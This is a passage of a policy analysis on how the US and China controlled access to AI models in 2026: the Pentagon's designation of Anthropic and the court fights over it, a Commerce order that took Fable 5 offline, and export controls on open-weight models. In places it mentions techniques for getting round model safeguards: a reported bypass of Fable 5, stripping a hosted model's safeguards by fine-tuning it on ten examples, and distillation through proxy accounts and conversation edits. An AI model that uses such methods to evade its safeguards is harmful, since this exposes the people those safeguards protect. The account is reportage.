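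At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would name it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

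### What the designation did

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Agencies that depended on it, like the Pentagon, had up to six months. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

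Civilian agencies acted the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Pentagon used Claude more, so it gave its units 180 days to remove the model.

Hegseth's formal decisions of 3 March were narrower than his post. They relied on two government purchasing laws, neither of which gives him power over a contractor's unrelated business. Under the designation that survives, a contractor may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that this boundary is unclear. A contractor might run its payroll on software that contains Claude, or have the same staff work on military and civilian projects. Some contractors may therefore drop Anthropic completely, which would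 partly bring about the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total loss for 2026 would be several billion dollars. The company was worth over $900 billion by September, so the designation did not cripple it. But Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, so it is hard to tell how much the designation would have hurt Anthropic without the courts.

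### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
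| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Suspension refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The Washington judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed the financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, and found that the balance "cuts in favor of the government" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

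Lin's August ruling went against the government on nearly every point. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a later version. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

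The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. She also found that Anthropic was not an adversary under section 3252. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

The appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law before him depends on what a supplier does to a product, not on the supplier's motives. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which he counted as manipulating it. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He cited tasks Claude had refused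 for government users and a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

Lin had given such incidents little weight. The refusals in the case before her came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

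The courts drew opposite conclusions from the government's willingness to deal with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin took this as a sign that Michael did not really think the company was a threat. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI, which suggested that it objected to the contract terms, not the articles.

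The appeals court's worry about future versions of Claude is reasonable, because a supplier can train a model to refuse a task and tests may not reveal every refusal. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. Other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same worry would apply to them. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose its supplier carefully, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for their own military work.

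Under the ruling, the government could treat many ordinary suppliers as risks. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. She thought Congress was concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that was open about its restrictions.

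Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the ban, because each court ruled on a different law. Michael announced on 3 September that the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). A day earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said "we trust Anthropic", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

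On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

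OpenAI, which agreed to supply the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, says its contracts contain similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from July that rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If the contracts match the principles, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. However, the contracts could be weaker than the terms Anthropic sought if they prohibit only what is already illegal. Amodei reportedly dismissed the protections OpenAI had announced as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

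### The evening of 12 June

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA reportedly began using it that month. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use.

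Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Service ended that night. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received an answer just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59.

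By that record, Anthropic took about four hours and 38 minutes to carry out the order. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later. Anthropic's older models kept working, and the error message suggested one of them as a substitute.

Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

### Why Americans lost access too

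The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably identify them (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). An email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would have shut out travelling Americans and still let in foreigners living in the United States. Many businesses also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic may never deal directly with the person using it.

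Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American organisations that knew their employees' nationalities, but this would have been difficult to set up in an evening, and a mistake could have broken export law. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington.

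### The flaw and who reported it

An Amazon researcher found what seemed to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Officials feared that attackers could use the method to break into computers. Reddie calls the discussions that followed "frenzied".

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud, but it also develops competing models. It therefore had commercial reasons both to protect Anthropic and to welcome its difficulties, and we can't infer from either why Jassy spoke to officials. Reddie mentions only a report of a flaw, not a request that the government ban a model. Amazon itself had not cut off anyone, but its warning was enough to start a process that ended with the models offline.

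Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In the statement Willison quotes, it said the demonstration had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. It also said the government had given it only spoken evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

The government's side is harder to judge because neither party had published the letter by mid-June. Hoefer mentions a report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. If the report is true, the government had a stronger reason to act than the flaw alone. At least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work described it as defensive research rather than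 a way around the safeguards.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Like other is-informed letters, this one imposed a licence requirement on a single company without a public rule. Two parts of export law could support the letter.

The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that a licence is required, which describes the June letter well. But the act also calls for several departments to identify such technologies together, with a chance for the public to comment. Hoefer points out that officials made this decision privately rather than through public rulemaking, and it is unclear how far other departments took part. The government would have to argue that an urgent threat let it impose the control before completing that process.

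The other possible basis is a provision on military intelligence in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia or a few other countries. BIS would not need to make a general finding about the technology, and the reported Chinese access would fit the provision. Applying it to every foreigner is harder to justify, because Commerce would have to show that serving a Canadian nurse or one of Anthropic's foreign engineers created such a risk. Commerce could argue that a user's official nationality reveals little about who will end up with the results, but that is also true of American users.

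Either way, there has to be an export. When someone uses Fable 5, only the question and answer travel, while the model's parameters stay on the server. BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, so companies could reasonably have thought the same of hosting a model. The House voted in January to add remote access to the export act, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not clearly cover it.

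The government's best reply is that a model gives its users more than computing capacity. A model that explains how to attack a particular system may pass on controlled technical knowledge, as in a deemed export. This argument works for individual answers, but it is hard to extend to all use of Fable 5 because most people's questions had nothing to do with controlled technology.

The order probably had a stronger legal basis where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who could examine the models' parameters or source code, because giving them access is much closer to an ordinary deemed export. But Anthropic had already chosen to trust these employees, and barring them could have slowed its work on repairing the flaw.

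Reddie considers the question of hosted access unsettled. No court resolved it, because the controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic would have had trouble getting a quick ruling anyway, since most decisions under the export act are exempt from the ordinary law on challenging agencies. Anthropic had gotten the Pentagon's measures suspended within weeks partly because that exemption did not apply to them.

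### Added risk or capability alone

Hoefer describes two ways a government could decide which models to restrict. It could restrict only models that add materially to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too.

Anthropic argued that if GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses, Fable 5 added little risk, and closing it denied attackers very little while hurting companies that used it to protect themselves. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order, apparently for similar reasons.

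This was a good answer to the demonstration Anthropic had seen, but a few minor flaws are little evidence of everything Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Anthropic had offered the first Mythos model only to selected organisations, so it evidently did not think its most capable models were interchangeable with other companies' models. To settle the matter, someone would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models on harder tasks, without the safeguards.

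The argument for judging capability alone is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is strongest for downloadable models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, so waiting a few days for better evidence is less dangerous. Waiting still carries some risk, because users keep any weaknesses they have found, and a competitor can train its own model on answers it has collected.

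Hoefer notes that a capability test is also easier to administer. Officials need to test only one model, whereas measuring added risk requires knowing what every other available model can do. But nearly every leading model has some capability that could worry a security official. If the government had applied the capability test consistently, it would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well, assuming Anthropic was right about what that model could do.

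Added risk seems the better test for a hosted model, as long as the government can make the comparison quickly. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release under agreements with their developers. But the government has not published a standard that connects its test results to restrictions, so a developer cannot know before a launch what would lead to another letter.

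### Release by list

In the letter that relaxed the Mythos 5 order, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex. These were major American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model.

The list solved the nationality problem that had led to the shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check only whether a person's employer was on it. But it also let Commerce decide which organisations got a new model first. A company left off the list could fall behind a listed competitor, and there was no published procedure for joining.

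The original order covered every foreign national, so it treated allied countries the same as China, whereas export rules for chips are usually less strict for close allies. The relaxed version favoured American organisations, so a British hospital or a Japanese bank that wanted to check its software for weaknesses still had to wait. For a government deciding how far to rely on American models, the June order is a more worrying precedent than Microsoft's suspensions of individual customers, because one letter cut off everyone abroad.

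OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, at the government's request. A request is gentler than an order and lets a company agree on sensible precautions, but it leaves no formal decision to appeal. After the Fable shutdown, a developer had good reason to expect that refusing could lead to something worse, so such requests are only partly voluntary.

### What governs releases now

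Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an order that was supposed to settle how the government would deal with new models. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but cancelled the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had phoned Trump.

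Executive Order 14409 asks officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The framework would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

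The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two of them. This was legally compatible with the order, because the clause only prevents officials from using that section to create a licensing system and the order leaves powers under other laws, such as the export act, untouched. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government. Developers therefore could not rely on the clause as a promise that they would not need permission.

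On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have internal teams and outside auditors check their controls, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's Amodei signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company.

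In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described testing under the June order as voluntary and run by the NSA. An American developer can therefore release a hosted model without seeking permission, but Commerce can send the developer a letter the same week. BIS's November rule on remote access did not clarify when Commerce might send such a letter, and it removed the only published export control on closed models.

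## Downloadable models: hosting sites, company bans and China's draft export licence

The Commerce Department's letter could take Fable 5 offline in an evening because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. DeepSeek's models can't be taken offline by letter, because the company publishes their weights for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

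### Why nobody can call a model back

An open-weight model is a set of files. Anyone who has them can run the model without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot see the user's requests, refuse them or switch the model off. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of smaller models on ordinary computers (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

The largest models need far more hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to its name, and storing them at 4 bits each takes 1.2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes at least nine of these chips, and a standard server has eight. Many users would have to rent the chips from a cloud company, which could refuse to serve them.

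Two American companies have tried to withdraw model weights after copies had spread. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites with copies, but the files kept circulating. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and soon withdrew it because they had missed a required safety test. People who had already downloaded it posted it again.

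| Who can refuse | Latest moment | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before publication | A leak, or a rival's open model |
| State that licenses publication | Before publication | A developer in another country |
| Hosting site | Before each download | Another site, or direct file-sharing |
| Cloud company that runs the model for customers | Any time | Another cloud company, or the user's own chips |
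| Chip supplier | Before delivery | Older, rented or smuggled chips |

### Hosting sites and American sanctions

Hugging Face and GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing program code, must obey US Treasury sanctions because both are American, but two exemptions protect much of what they do. The export regulations exempt most published software, and the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", such as finished books and films. A published model resembles a finished work, but it is unsettled whether model weights qualify as informational materials. That exemption also does not clearly cover services such as private storage and paid accounts.

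GitHub's restrictions in 2019 roughly followed that line. It blocked private projects and paid accounts for users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and a few other places, but left public projects open to them. GitHub restored full service to Iranian developers in January 2021, after obtaining a Treasury licence.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub removed the program's code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury said Americans could still copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. The removal probably went further than the law required, but a hosting company risks only complaints by removing too much, compared with heavy penalties for removing too little.

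The same question could arise over Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies that had stolen American technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If the administration sanctioned Alibaba, Hugging Face would probably have to close Alibaba's account. Other users' copies of Alibaba's models might stay up under the Treasury's reasoning on Tornado Cash, and Alibaba would still have its own site, ModelScope.

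Sites also remove models for their own reasons. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from one of 4chan's most hateful boards. States can block whole sites, as China did with Hugging Face in 2023. Chinese developers kept publishing there for foreign users. People in China turned to ModelScope and to copies of Hugging Face's collection on other servers.

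### Bans by country and ownership

Companies can restrict access to hosted models much more strictly. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers that from 9 July it would block requests from countries it did not support, including China. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, continued to serve eligible Chinese business customers from data centres outside China.

Anthropic's ban covers ownership as well as location. Since September 2025 its terms have excluded any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot get access by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic said Chinese law could force these companies to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude to train competing models.

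No US law required either ban. Each company imposed its ban through its terms of service, so an excluded customer cannot apply to a government agency for a licence.

Customers can still hide who they are. The House committees on homeland security and on China reported that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Training a new model on such answers is called distillation. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it.

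In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts. Among other defences, it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that could help them extract the model's reasoning (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A developer that has published its weights cannot add such a defence to copies people already have.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate that such defences could help leave Chinese models nine months behind American ones. In September, open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. The nine-month estimate is a poor measure of the company bans' effect, because Chinese developers were also losing access to rented chips at the time.

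### China's three tests

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export some models. It would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or need a licence to export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the additions. China used the catalogue in an earlier dispute with Washington, adding algorithms in 2020 after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

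The licence requirement covers a large model's "core technology", which includes its weights, source code and important checkpoints (versions saved during training). A model needs to meet only one of three tests.

The computing test applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, as does a California law. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached that threshold, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk (2026).

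Many Chinese models stay far below that threshold because they are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, or fragment of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 95 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it reported for the older Qwen3 models, training would have taken about 2.05 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion). Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 175 trillion tokens.

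The size test covers models with at least two trillion total parameters. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models that meet it: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models near or above one trillion, so their next releases could also reach the threshold. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the test by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under American limits, though the model might be weaker.

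A model meets the ranking test if it is in the world's top ten at the time of export. This test is the hardest to predict because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or volume of use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and models from most of the leading American labs scored in between. A cheap model could miss the top ten for performance and still meet the test on volume of use. Rankings also change so often that a model could enter or leave the top ten between the signing of a contract and delivery.

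Under separate entries that apply to models of any size, China would ban exports of models trained on its "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes an exclusion for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, but the developer must also meet other conditions, such as ensuring the model does not reproduce the data.

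### When a model counts as exported

For a model that meets one of the three tests, the draft and the commerce ministry's accompanying answers distinguish between using it and receiving it:

| What the Chinese developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users' requests through an app, website or software connection | No licence |
| Puts a "lightweight" version on users' devices | No licence, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
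| Moves the model to its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic if officials consider the risk controllable |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| Published the weights earlier | Outside the controls |

China's draft licence rule exempts hosted models, whereas the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models in June. Beijing gives up little by the exemption, because officials can later order the Chinese company hosting a model to cut off its users.

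The rule for published weights protects people who have already downloaded DeepSeek or Qwen models, but it does not exempt new releases from the licence requirement. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) stresses that a first release does not count as "already public". ChinaTalk notes that developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final.

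The ministry says automatic licences would basically let exports go ahead as soon as a company files. If it keeps to that, the draft will hardly slow open releases. But developers would still have to file first, and the ministry could later become more selective about automatic approvals. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the process would mean in practice. He also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies (Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

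### Registration now, rules later

The announcement's registration rules took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register listed technologies with the ministry before transferring their ownership abroad or licensing them for use there, even if the export had already begun. They must also register a change of control to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the change-of-control rule with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

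National Law Review describes registration as a filing, not an approval, but an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV gave a different impression. It said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The wording may be loose. But if companies come to regard registration as permission, officials could discourage a release by leaving a filing unanswered, even without a formal power to refuse it.

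The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed. Registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Some developers have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' hacking abilities, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They had reasons besides the draft. The security firm CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Alibaba can charge more easily for a model that competitors cannot download. Z.ai had taken precautions even before the draft, carrying out security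 reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August.

Graham Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and then for ensuring "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading only the first of these calls. The draft fits his view, since it promises easy approval for open releases while creating a licence that could make them harder.

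### Why American rules left published weights alone

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights from its control on model weights. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since withholding a model achieves little when a better one is free. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

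A ban on publishing model weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Around 2000, American courts treated encryption source code as speech protected by the First Amendment. A court might see weights differently, because people can read source code but learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers.

American policy on open models now mostly concerns Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share of open-weight models in overall use may be higher, because OpenRouter's figure does not count models that companies run on their own machines. Much of their appeal is their low price, since American hosted models cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

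On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems, contractors' federal work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek under an order from the Department of Homeland Security. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, but removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

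The comparison holds for dependence on future models but not for a sudden cut-off. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through American providers, so Alibaba could not disable the current Qwen, though it could refuse to publish the next one. If Beijing began refusing export licences, Airbnb would have time to find a replacement while its model slowly fell behind newer ones.

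The report also warns of security flaws that ordinary tests might miss. Uren calls this warning "a bit handwavy", since any AI model could have such flaws. He prefers the recommendation to build a competitive American alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

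The administration has been more cautious than the committee chairmen. It has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but three people told Reuters that officials wanted to avoid restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Commerce considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List in 2025 and describes this as a way to block American access to their technology. The list is poorly suited to that, because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company rather than what they download from it. By October Commerce had listed no Chinese developer over its open models, and it held back a wider set of additions to the list to avoid friction with Beijing.

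A better-suited power is the one the Commerce Department used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That ban also stopped updates, which antivirus software needs to stay useful. A downloaded model works without updates, so to enforce a similar ban the government would have to find the companies still running it.

### Restricting release or keeping models open

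Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A state can still intervene in the decision to publish a model, and it can restrict the supply of computing power. Restricting computing power is much better at preventing new models than at stopping people from using existing ones. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, whereas nine H200s can hold one of the largest Chinese models and a laptop can run many smaller ones.

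Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models may reduce safety. Only 39 countries host data centres of the large public clouds, and only 30 of those have the processors that AI needs. For most other countries, a downloadable model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign company. If governments blocked these downloads, Gomes expects that some users would turn to unofficial copies and offshore providers, where nobody would monitor them.

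The argument about access is strong, but the argument about safety has less evidence behind it. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade bans, but it doesn't show that they do more harm than they would with free access.

Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could then change its training service or suspend a customer, options that a developer doesn't have when someone alters its published model in the same way.

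The case for requiring a licence before publication is therefore strongest for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download. It is weak for a model that only matches existing open ones, because a refusal would deprive users of a useful tool without hindering attackers much. Even for a more dangerous model, one country's refusal only delays access until a developer elsewhere publishes something comparable.

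## Vetoes shared among states: CoCom, Wassenaar and proposals for AI chips

A state that refuses an export on its own may lose the sale to an ally. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies tried to prevent this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and any member could block an exception. Some researchers now propose that several states share control of AI chips in a similar way, partly through hardware inside the chips.

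### How one objection stopped a sale

CoCom met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. All members had to agree to add or remove an item, so one government could keep a product on the list long after the others wanted to sell it.

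A company that wanted to sell a listed product to the Soviet Union applied to its own government. For less sensitive goods, that government could approve the sale itself and report it to CoCom. It had to submit other requests to the committee in Paris, where a single objection was enough to block them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States opposed almost all such requests for sales to the Soviet Union from 1980 to 1989.

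Each member government enforced CoCom's lists under its own law. CoCom itself could not fine a company or stop a shipment, so a determined member could ignore the others. In 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying the stricter list that members had adopted for China, and most other members soon did the same.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape submarine propellers very precisely, making the propellers quieter and the submarines harder to track.

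Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model that did not need CoCom's approval, so the other members never had a chance to object. A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted the company's denials.

The affair became public in 1987. Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It is unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, whose submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

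CoCom's veto worked only if companies described their goods honestly or national officials caught false descriptions. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power has a similar weakness, because it relies on data centre operators knowing who their customers are.

### From a veto to national discretion

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments wanted Russia's cooperation and Western companies wanted Russian customers. CoCom's members did not agree on which countries they should restrict instead. They closed the committee on 31 March 1994 but kept applying its lists while they negotiated a replacement. Thirty-three states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. It now has 42 members.

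Wassenaar's members still agree on the control lists by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members tell one another when they refuse to export sensitive goods. Another member may still approve essentially the same sale, but if it does so within three years, it should report the approval within 60 days. A buyer refused by one member can therefore try another, and the first government may learn of the sale only after the goods have arrived.

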